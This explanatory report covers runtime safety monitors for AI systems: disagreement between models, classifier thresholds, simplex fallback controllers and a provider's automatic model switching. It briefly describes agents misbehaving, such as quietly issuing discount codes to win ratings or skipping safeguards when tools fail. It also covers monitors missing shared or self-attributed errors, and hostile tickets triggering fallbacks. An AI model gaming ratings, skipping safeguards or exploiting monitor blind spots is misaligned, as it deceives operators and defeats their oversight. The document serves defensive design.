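Researchers usually judge these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. On multiple-choice questions, Gorbett and Jana's method averaged 0.75, about the same as comparing the two models' answers (0.76). On school arithmetic, it averaged only 0.62, compared with 0.90 for comparing answers. An operator who has the resources to have the second model write out its own answer should therefore normally do so.

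### Repeated samples, copies and other developers' models

The answers can come from one model sampled repeatedly, from retrained copies of it, or from models by different developers. Repeated samples are the easiest to get and reveal when a model is guessing, but they are much less useful when it is confidently wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. These figures imply that a monitor that raised an alarm whenever agreement fell below 80% would detect about 29% of the model's errors and wrongly flag about 17% of its correct answers. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason step by step, the same monitor would detect 61% of errors and wrongly flag 27% of correct answers. GPT-4.1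 has long been superseded, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that the more consistent model was harder to monitor this way.

Taking more samples from the same model doesn't solve the problem. Hamidieh and colleagues tested five small open models on trivia questions and found that 20 answers from one model gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model, while one answer from each of the five gave 0.84 to 0.93. The advantage was smaller when they pooled all ten tasks, with 0.75 for the five models and 0.71 for a single model.

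Retrained copies start from different random settings but learn from the same data, so they probably share many mistakes. Few operators could afford to retrain a large language model. Hamidieh and colleagues tried something similar by adding random noise to parts of a model. The noisy copies sometimes improved detection, but less than models from other developers did.

Comparing a model with other developers' models can also make a monitor worse. On arithmetic problems, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the other four reduced the monitor's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63, perhaps because they often disagreed with Llama when it was right. Disagreement is also a less reliable sign of error on tasks with many good answers, because models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

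Grading gives a direct measure of how well disagreement between models detects errors. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), models from three developers each graded about 1,000 student answers as pass or fail. GPT made 154 errors, and all three models were wrong on 89 of them, so disagreement exposed the other 65, or 42%. Of the 155 disagreements in total, 90 were false alarms, affecting about 11% of the answers that GPT had graded correctly.

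| Trigger | Study | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 80% agreement among 50 answers, GPT-4.1 | Ding | 29% | 17% |
| The same, GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step | Ding | 61% | 27% |
| Any disagreement among three developers' models | *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* | 42% | 11% |
| Classifier on an agent's actions | Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% |

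The monitors can't be ranked because their tasks are too different. The classifier had to recognise particular kinds of dangerous action, while the other monitors looked for any wrong answer to a hard question. But a false alarm rate above 10% would be a serious problem on a desk where nearly every refund is correct.

### When the models agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every model makes in the same way. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and both are wrong on 4%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about the rate Elliot Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, then they agree on a wrong answer to $0.04 \times 0.6 = 2.4\%$ of all questions, and no disagreement threshold can catch these errors.

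In the same figures, the main system is wrong on 10% of questions. Disagreement exposes errors on 7.6% of questions, so the monitor's detection rate is 76%. On another 6% of questions, the main system is right and the second model is wrong, which gives a false alarm rate of 6.7% of the main system's correct answers. Of the answers that pass the monitor, 2.8% are wrong.

The second model can't also be the fallback. If the desk adopts the second model's answer whenever the two models differ, it always ends up with the second model's answer, which is wrong on 10% of questions. Switching fixes the main system's errors on 6% of questions but introduces new errors on another 6%. The desk has to send disagreements to something else, such as a third model, a program that reads the payment record or a member of staff.

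Adding models makes an agreed error less likely. *LLMs as a Jury* gives a formula for the chance that all $M$ models choose the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)c + j}{c + j}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that an erring model gives the wrong answer the others tend to give. The two-model example corresponds to $a = 0.9$, $\rho = 1/3$ and $s \approx 0.77$. Adding a third model of the same kind reduces agreed errors from 2.4% to 1.0% of questions, and adding a fourth reduces them to 0.5%. But if any disagreement triggers an alarm, the false alarm rate rises from 7% to 11% with three models and 15% with four.

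The formula assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose the shared wrong answer on every question. If erring models instead always choose it on 60% of questions and never on the rest, three models still agree on a wrong answer 1.3% of the time. Measured rates can be much higher on hard questions. Four models from different families all chose the same wrong option on 14.3% of 1,000 ten-option questions. However, their majority answer was right less than half the time on these questions, and that accuracy would be unacceptable on a refund desk.

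Comparing models' answers is least effective at catching errors in approve-or-refuse decisions. Kim, Vouk and McAllister point out in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* that all wrong answers are identical when only two answers are possible. This is why comparing the three graders' answers revealed none of the errors they shared. Models' mistakes can differ if each model is asked for an amount and a destination instead of a yes or no.

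Requiring a very large panel to agree isn't practical either. In the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. But a rule that required all 15 to agree would raise an alarm even when only the weakest model was wrong.

A monitor can instead test the answers on which models agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions for which all eight candidate answers were the same. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three ordinary benchmarks, and 79% on a very hard one. The study then retrieved evidence against each agreed answer and asked the question again. On the three ordinary benchmarks, wrong answers changed 14–27% of the time and right ones 3–6%. Simply telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.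 Retrieving opposing evidence catches only a minority of agreed errors, and one small model changed up to 28% of its correct answers, so an operator should try the method on its own model first.

### What disagreement offers that a classifier can't

The advantage of using disagreement is that it needs no labelled examples of the fault. Anthropic could collect only 52 real cases of overstepping from its staff's use of a popular product. A refund desk would have no examples of a new kind of mistake, and nobody could write a rule for a mistake they had not imagined. If the main system misreads a new type of gift card, models without that flaw will from the first day propose different refunds.

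Trained monitors can also fail on unfamiliar material. *LLMs as a Jury* compared agreement among models with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. Agreement matched the best verifier on the kind of mathematics the verifiers had been trained for and beat all four on science questions. Gorbett and Jana also argue for using disagreement between models, but they accept that if an operator can collect labelled data, a trained system is the right choice for deciding when to call a stronger model.

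Operators who measure disagreement between models still benefit from having some correct labels. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' mistakes in 100 items from tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. An operator without correct labels would have thought the panel more reliable than it was. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* therefore uses a small set of trusted labels to choose between ordinary voting and a method that gives less weight to agreement between judges that make similar errors.

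Comparing models also detects problems only in the outputs the program compares. If an agent proposes the correct refund but also quietly issues a discount code to win a good rating, a program that compares only the refunds from three models will see that they match and miss the discount code. Catching it requires rules or classifiers that check the agent's actions.

### Monitors from the main system's own family

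Using the main system to check itself saves money but has two weaknesses. One is that a model is lenient about work that appears as its own earlier output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models as monitors of code and of agents' actions. In the coding test, ratings made in a fresh context separated working code from broken code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but the AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it. In another setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

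The bias depended on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. Telling the model that it wrote the code had little effect. Operators can largely avoid the bias by giving the action to the monitor in a new conversation. They should also test the monitor on actions the main system has just taken, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on other models' actions often failed to show the bias.

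The other weakness, shared errors, remains even in a fresh conversation. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a model that scored its own 12 attempts at olympiad problems picked a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 65% for a majority vote among the attempts. Using agreement among models from four developers raised the rate of correct picks to 73%, where the maximum possible was 79%.

A monitor from a different developer can fail in the same way as the model it checks. When Gorbett and Jana used a Qwen model to check a Mistral model of nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Using Mistral's own uncertainty instead gave 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. A monitor that uses both the second model's check and the first model's own uncertainty is less exposed to this problem.

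### Setting the threshold when violations are rare

A monitor with a lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. When violations are rare, most alarms are false, even if the monitor seems accurate.

Anthropic's two-stage classifier shows the trade-off. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. The table compares the two setups over a million actions, assuming that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a false alarm costs $2 of staff time, and a missed dangerous action does $400 of damage.

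| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| False alarms | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 0.1% | 2% |
| Cost of false alarms | $170,000 | $8,000 |
| Damage prevented | $37,000 | $33,000 |

The first stage alone would cost far more than it saved. Adding the second stage lets through ten additional dangerous actions but is clearly worthwhile, even though 98% of the remaining alarms are false. The first stage alone would be better only if each dangerous action caused more than about $15,600 in damage.

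The general rule compares the expected saving with the expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged action is a real violation, $B$ the damage that switching would prevent and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. Switching is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

With the figures above, the threshold is $2/402$, or about 0.5%. Alarms that pass both stages are above the threshold because they are genuine 2% of the time, while those the second stage rejects are genuine only about 0.01% of the time. $B$ is lower if the fallback may repeat the violation, and $C$ is higher if the fallback does the job less well.

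An operator can set the false alarm rate without any labelled violations, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. For example, a desk that handles 50,000 actions a month and has the staff to review 200 alarms can score a month's traffic and set the threshold so that 0.4% of actions exceed it.

The detection rate is harder to measure. At one violation in 10,000, the same desk would have only about five a month, so it has to plant some to test the monitor. Planted violations may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases, though the two sets contained different kinds of violation. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

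Even a low false alarm rate per action can add up over a long task. At 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 actions has about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Replacing the agent at the first alarm would therefore interrupt most long tasks even when the agent had done nothing wrong. Claude Code instead blocks the flagged action and lets the agent try another way. It hands approval back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This approach gives a misbehaving agent several attempts, so it is reasonable only where the monitor stops each flagged action before it takes effect.

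## Switching to a simple controller that can be verified

All the monitors described so far try to detect whether the main system is wrong. The monitor in the simplex architecture, called the decision module, instead checks only where the next command could lead and whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there. The main system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

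### Recoverable states

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts the items, and bubble sort, which is slow but can be proved correct, is the backup. A small verified layer lets the fast program move items but not add, delete or change them, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort takes over. Preventing changes to the items closes the gap in Melliar-Smith's sorting test, which could miss altered items. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

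Machines are harder to control this way because it is often impossible to check whether a steering command is right. Sha proposes letting a doubtful command through as long as the simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterwards.

The states from which it could do so form the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give an exact definition. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state one time step after command $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the command the simple controller would give in state $s$, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states for which

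$$R \cap U = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R.$$

Every state in $R$ is safe, and the simple controller's commands never take the system out of $R$. If the simple controller takes over while the system is in $R$, it can therefore keep the system safe indefinitely. So the simple controller takes over immediately if the main system's next command could take the system out of $R$ before the next check.

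A state can be currently safe but not recoverable. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall three metres away has not crashed yet, but it cannot stop in time.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. The earlier design makes a good fallback here because engineers understand it well and know its limits.

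Engineers have to verify that faults in the main system can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that both run on time, and that the simple controller works under the faults they have planned for. If all three hold, the shared-failure rate is zero, because the fallback works from every recoverable state, including those in which the main system fails. The remaining risk is that the proof or its assumptions are wrong, and engineers can include this risk in a reliability bound for the pair.

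### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The main system is untrusted and the fallback can only brake, at 5 m/s². Checking and switching take 0.3 seconds, during which the main system might accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The latest safe moment to switch follows in four steps:

1. During the 0.3 seconds, the car covers up to $20 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.3^2 = 6.09$ m.
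2. Its speed rises to as much as $20 + 2 \times 0.3 = 20.6$ m/s.
3. Braking from that speed takes $20.6^2 / (2 \times 5) = 42.44$ m.
4. The total is 48.53 m, so the switch must begin at least 48.5 m before the obstacle.

For speed $v$, delay $\tau$, worst-case acceleration $a$ and braking $b$, the distance is

$$v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

A slower check costs distance twice, because the car travels further before it brakes and is going faster when it does.

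| Delay | Distance before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 20.2 m/s | 40.8 m | 42.8 m |
| 0.3 s | 6.1 m | 20.6 m/s | 42.4 m | 48.5 m |
| 1 s | 21.0 m | 22.0 m/s | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |
| 2 s | 44.0 m | 24.0 m/s | 57.6 m | 101.6 m |

When the delay is near 0.3 seconds, each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 m to the stopping distance. A longer delay therefore lowers the safe speed. If the sensors can see only 50 m ahead, a car with a 0.3-second delay can safely travel at 20.3 m/s, but one with a one-second delay can travel at only 16.1 m/s. The time between checks also adds to the delay. If the decision module runs every 0.2 seconds, the car might cross the boundary just after a check, so the delay in the formula becomes 0.5 seconds and the stopping distance rises to 54.4 m.

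The calculation is valid only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road where the brakes give 3 m/s², the car needs 76.8 m. If the software followed its rule exactly and still switched at 48.5 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

### Neural Simplex: switching back and retraining

In the original design, the simple controller kept control until someone re-enabled the main one. This is safe, but if a rover's simple controller can only brake, the rover can't reach its destination while that controller is in charge. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture adds a rule for returning control to the neural controller and a way to correct that controller in the meantime.

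The rule for switching back to the neural controller has to be stricter than checking that the condition for switching away no longer holds, or control would flip back and forth. One option is to simulate the neural controller for several steps and switch back only if the simulation does not trigger another switch. A simpler option is to wait until the system is well clear of the boundary.

Phan and colleagues used the simpler option for a simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 fixed, circular obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s². A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than the braking distance plus a 0.21 m safety margin, which comes to 0.41 m at top speed. Control returns to the neural controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

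While the simple controller drives, the neural controller keeps proposing commands that don't reach the motors. The software simulates each proposal for one step and uses it for retraining, with a large penalty if it would have triggered a switch. The simple controller had to step in during 456 of 10,000 runs, for an average of about 16 seconds each. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller alone, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it would have needed the simple controller fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The simple controller still has to stay in place because of the eight remaining failures. About 71,000 retraining updates improved the neural controller more than 3 million extra samples of ordinary training did, probably because the updates concentrated on situations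 the rover had met.

The other case study is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. The simple controller can't remove insulin already delivered, so it can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the neural controller, and 250 of the first 400 simulated runs triggered a switch, but none of the remaining 9,600 did. In a separate test, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none.

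Both studies assume that the controllers can observe the full state and that the simulation matches reality. A real patient may respond to insulin differently from the model. The recoverable region also accounts only for low glucose. High glucose is dangerous too, and turning off the pump does not prevent it.

Retraining is reasonable here because the trigger is a calculation of the actual danger. If an operator retrained a refund agent to avoid a classifier's alarms, the agent might only learn to make bad refunds that the classifier misses.

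### Black-Box Simplex: checking each plan

Proving that a simple controller is safe can be very difficult, especially for several vehicles moving at once. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check on each plan while the system runs. Neither controller has to be verified, and the fallback can even be faulty. At each time step:

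1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is safe and repeating the last command forever would also be safe.
4. If it accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

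The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the two controllers do, provided the decision module is correct. If a check takes too long, the system keeps following the stored plan.

In simulation, robots using the design had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With seven robots, the fallback controller once produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the robots got out safely by following the previous plan. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected ten plans, but all the robots reached their targets and no two came closer than 1.724 units. Allowing for sensor errors or disturbances in the seven-robot case took about 2 milliseconds per check.

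The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Those networks handle one pair of aircraft at a time, and nobody had proved them safe for groups. The table compares how the networks performed on their own and inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

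| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the limit required.

The method still needs an accurate model and enough computing power to run it. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run at less than four times real time, so the two seconds between decisions would be enough to check only about seven seconds of flight. A real system would need faster code or more processors.

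### Recent work on learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, implemented the design on real hardware. They ran the neural controller under Linux and the safety functions in an isolated part of the same chip, so that a crash or a cyberattack on one side would not reach the other. In one experiment, the neural controller balanced a pendulum while an index measured how close the pendulum was to becoming unrecoverable. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back when it fell below 0.1. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond, but a full cycle that included the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4 available.

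To save time, they left out part of the switching rule. Their monitor checked the pendulum's current state but not the state the next command would produce, so one bad command could in theory have made the pendulum unrecoverable. They accepted this risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was very cautious, and the pendulum never became unrecoverable in their tests. But without checking the predicted state, the design no longer guarantees safety.

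They also built a rover with speed limits that tightened as it approached an obstacle. It stopped in time when driven straight at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller than this test would justify because full-sized zones would have caused constant false alarms in a corridor two metres wide.

False alarms are a serious problem on the road as well. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) paired a learned driving model with a simple obstacle detector that uses laser range measurements. Geometry guarantees that the detector finds any obstacle tall enough for its distance from the car. If the driving model misses one, the car brakes to a stop. In a simulation where the driving model missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the detector and in none with it. But when the obstacle was in the next lane,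 the car with the detector finished its route in only one run of ten, because it kept braking for something it would have passed safely.

Bansal and colleagues raised this to seven runs by giving the safety layer the learned model's estimate of where the lanes were. They prove that this doesn't weaken the original guarantee, which covers only failures of obstacle detection, as long as lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. As Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows, such functions can still fail on the same inputs, such as a road in heavy rain. If both failed at once, the safety layer might place an obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was correct, that the sensors worked and that nothing else on the road was moving.

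In another test, Bansal and colleagues told the planning software which obstacle it had missed and gave it a chance to replan before the brakes took over. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs. The policy gate in the refund example works the same way.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend simplex for machines that use language and vision models. They distinguish shielding, which blocks or changes a single action, from switching, which takes control away. They also warn that a monitor can act only on what its inputs show. If the perception software leaves a pedestrian out of its list of objects, the car may hit someone even if every later check is correct. Bansal and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the safety layer its own way of detecting obstacles.

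### An aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for drones with components, such as machine learning, that can't pass normal certification. The best-known example is the system that stops US Air Force F-16s from flying into the ground. The pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, is the unverified controller. An autopilot takes over when impact is imminent and gives control back when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

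The standard defines coverage as the set of conditions in which the monitors can detect a problem and some fallback can handle it. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions the monitors cover and $D_F$ is the set the fallbacks cover, coverage is $D_M \cap D_F$. On a refund desk, for example, a monitor that detects wrong amounts adds no coverage if the fallback can correct only wrong destinations.

Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, set the trigger inside the true safety limit, and give the fallback only validated data. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between the main system and the fallback. It also advises against using the architecture to compensate for a badly designed main system. Most of this advice would apply equally to AI agents.

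### What replaces the physics for a language model agent

To use simplex with a language model agent, an operator needs substitutes for $f$, which predicts the next state, and $R$, the recoverable region. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls this an open question. Projects that borrow the design make weaker claims for it than control engineers do. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests whether a language model's advice to industrial operators is admissible, states that it doesn't inherit simplex's formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate always enforces its approval procedure, but it gives only probabilistic assurance that an approved change is good.

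Some effects of an agent's actions are as predictable as a car's braking. A program can calculate exactly how a $200 refund changes a shop's balance, but not what a customer will do after reading a misleading message. Some facts also emerge too late for any check. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can certify a property that depends on information that arrives later. For example, a refund for a lost parcel may look correct until the courier finds the parcel on the customer's porch.

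The closest equivalent to a recoverable region is the set of states that the fallback can still repair. *POLAR* (2026) cites the usual definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. A fallback must be able to reach an acceptable state, though not necessarily the earlier one, with its own permissions and before the harm becomes permanent. A deleted file with a backup is recoverable, unless only the main system has access to the backup.

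Few agents can reverse their effects on the outside world, such as payments and deletions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found this to be the rarest capability. An agent restored from a saved copy may repeat a payment it has already made. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never happened, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. Actions meant to compensate for a mistake can also fail, for example when a shop tries to recover money from an account that the customer has closed.

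Operators should therefore check recoverability before the agent acts. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a system that does this for files. When a tool fails, an agent may finish the job in a way that skips a safeguard, so the system keeps the safety requirements outside the agent's plan. Before the agent changes a file, the system confirms that a separate, identical copy exists, rather than relying on the agent having run the backup tool. This is close to the simplex rule, because the system checks the actual state and not the agent's account of it.

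An agent's equivalent of stopping distance is the harm it can do between the trigger and the moment it loses access. Suppose a refund agent can pay out $300 every five seconds, and a check that runs alongside it takes 20 seconds to raise an alarm and cut it off. The agent can send four more refunds in that time, worth $1,200. If the shop can afford to lose $2,000, the check must trigger by the time $800 has gone to destinations the shop can't confirm. If the shop held every payment for an hour, the fallback could cancel all of these refunds before they went out.

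In the car example, the engine limits how much worse things can get before the brakes engage. For an agent, only its permissions set such a limit. An operator can calculate the worst case for a refund tool capped at $300, but not for a tool that runs any command on the shop's servers. The simplest way to get something like a simplex guarantee is to give the agent narrow tools.

Without such limits, the evidence is statistical. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's state, restores it after an attack and removes the agent's tools in steps if the trouble continues. It returns them after a period of safe behaviour. Together with input filters and checks on each action, this reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42% on average. These reductions are useful, but a braking controller that failed this often would be unacceptable.

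### Safe defaults, and when stopping is harmful

A braking car has an obvious safe state. Agents have several candidates, and each can do harm in some circumstances.

| Agent's action | Safe default | When the default does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund | Hold the payment | The customer needs the money by a deadline |
| Changing records | Allow read-only access | A half-finished change has left the records inconsistent |
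| Sending a message | Save it as a draft | The message is an urgent warning |
| Installing new software | Keep the old version running | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the old version |
| Answering a request | Refuse and refer it to a person | Nobody is available |

A pause is usually the best default because it keeps the other options open, but it works only if the situation allows a delay. Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks. An agent that can read customer records and still write replies can send one customer's address to another. Refusal is safe only if the request isn't urgent or someone else can deal with it.

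Some tasks can't safely stop halfway. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so in Mehmood and colleagues' initial safe plan, the F-16s flew in circles that never met. Suppose an agent exchanges a faulty tablet by cancelling the original order and then creating a new one. If the operator stops the agent between the two steps, the customer has no order. The Black-Box approach would be to store a short script that can complete or reverse the exchange, and check that it works, before the agent cancels anything. This is practical for routine tasks with a few known steps, but a script isn't enough to hand over a long, unfinished task.

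When stopping and continuing can both do harm, someone has to decide in advance which harm is worse. The artificial pancreas turns off the insulin because an overdose can't be reversed, whereas high glucose can be treated later. But leaving the pump off all night would be dangerous, so a safe default also needs a time limit and a person who will respond before that limit is reached.

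## How language model services switch models when a classifier fires

Some of the largest AI services already switch models automatically. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with classifiers that pass requests on certain subjects to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which is available to vetted partners, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

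Switching models in this way is mainly a safeguard against misuse by users, rather than misbehavior by the model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that people could misuse Fable 5's skills in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It chose to fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing because a weaker model's reply is more useful than no reply.

### The sequence in Anthropic's apps

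Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for users, describes a sequence of five steps:

1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check every request. They also check everything else the model reads, including its memory, files, web search results and data from connected services.
2. If a classifier detects a restricted subject, it blocks Fable 5's response, sometimes partway through.
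3. The app runs the same request on a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus line, in the same conversation.
4. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user selects Fable 5 again.

Going back to Fable 5 may not work because the blocked request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or pick another model.

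The classifiers check everything the model reads, so text written by someone other than the operator can cause a switch. If a refund desk ran on Fable 5 with switching turned on, a customer who pasted attack code into a ticket might be able to move the conversation to a weaker model. The desk would have to test its fallback model on hostile tickets as well as ordinary ones.

### Which model takes over

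At launch, the fallback model was always Opus 4.8. By October 2026, the fallback depended on the subject, according to the Fable help page and its companion, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. "Dual-use" biology is work that could help a medical researcher or someone making a weapon.

| Subject | From Fable 5 and 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
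| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model in the apps; no recommended fallback in the API | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The routes differ because the fallback has to be weak enough in the subject that triggered the switch. Opus 5 can handle Fable 5's blocked biology requests because Anthropic judges it less capable at the long research tasks that worry the company most. Blocked cybersecurity requests need a different fallback because Opus 5's own cybersecurity classifiers would send many of them on to Opus 4.8.

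The late November 2026 version of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, adds two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, to those whose classifiers can decline a request. It doesn't give each model's default routes, so developers have to read the answering model's name from each response.

### Why developers have to turn switching on

Fable 5 doesn't switch models by default when other companies' software uses it through the Claude API (a programming interface). If a request is blocked, the API returns an ordinary response that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually includes a category, such as cyber or bio. The developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model, name up to three models for the API to try in order, or write the retry code themselves.

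The API's details suggest several reasons for leaving this choice to developers. A developer may have tested its product with one particular model and not want another to answer. The request may use a feature that the fallback lacks. Developers also pay separately for each attempt that produces output, and for some blocked requests that produce none. Anthropic can show a notice in its own apps, but it can't ensure that another company's software does.

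Switching can also fail without anyone noticing. A refusal has the same status code as a successful response, so error monitoring won't detect it. The fallback setting doesn't apply to model calls that an agent's tools make, so those calls can lack a fallback even when the agent has one. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer receives the refusal. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the counts diverge. An outage of the main model doesn't trigger this fallback, so developers need a separate safeguard for outages.

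Once a conversation has switched to the fallback model, the API sends its later requests straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block. If the classifier blocks an answer partway through streaming, the fallback continues from the text already sent, without the first model's reasoning or tool calls from that answer.

Anthropic's servers will switch only to other Claude models on a permitted list. A developer who wants to fall back to another company's model has to write the retry code, and nothing in the API helps the developer choose a model with different faults.

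### What the published rates measure

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and they blocked almost all biology. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing after the change. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly stay with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

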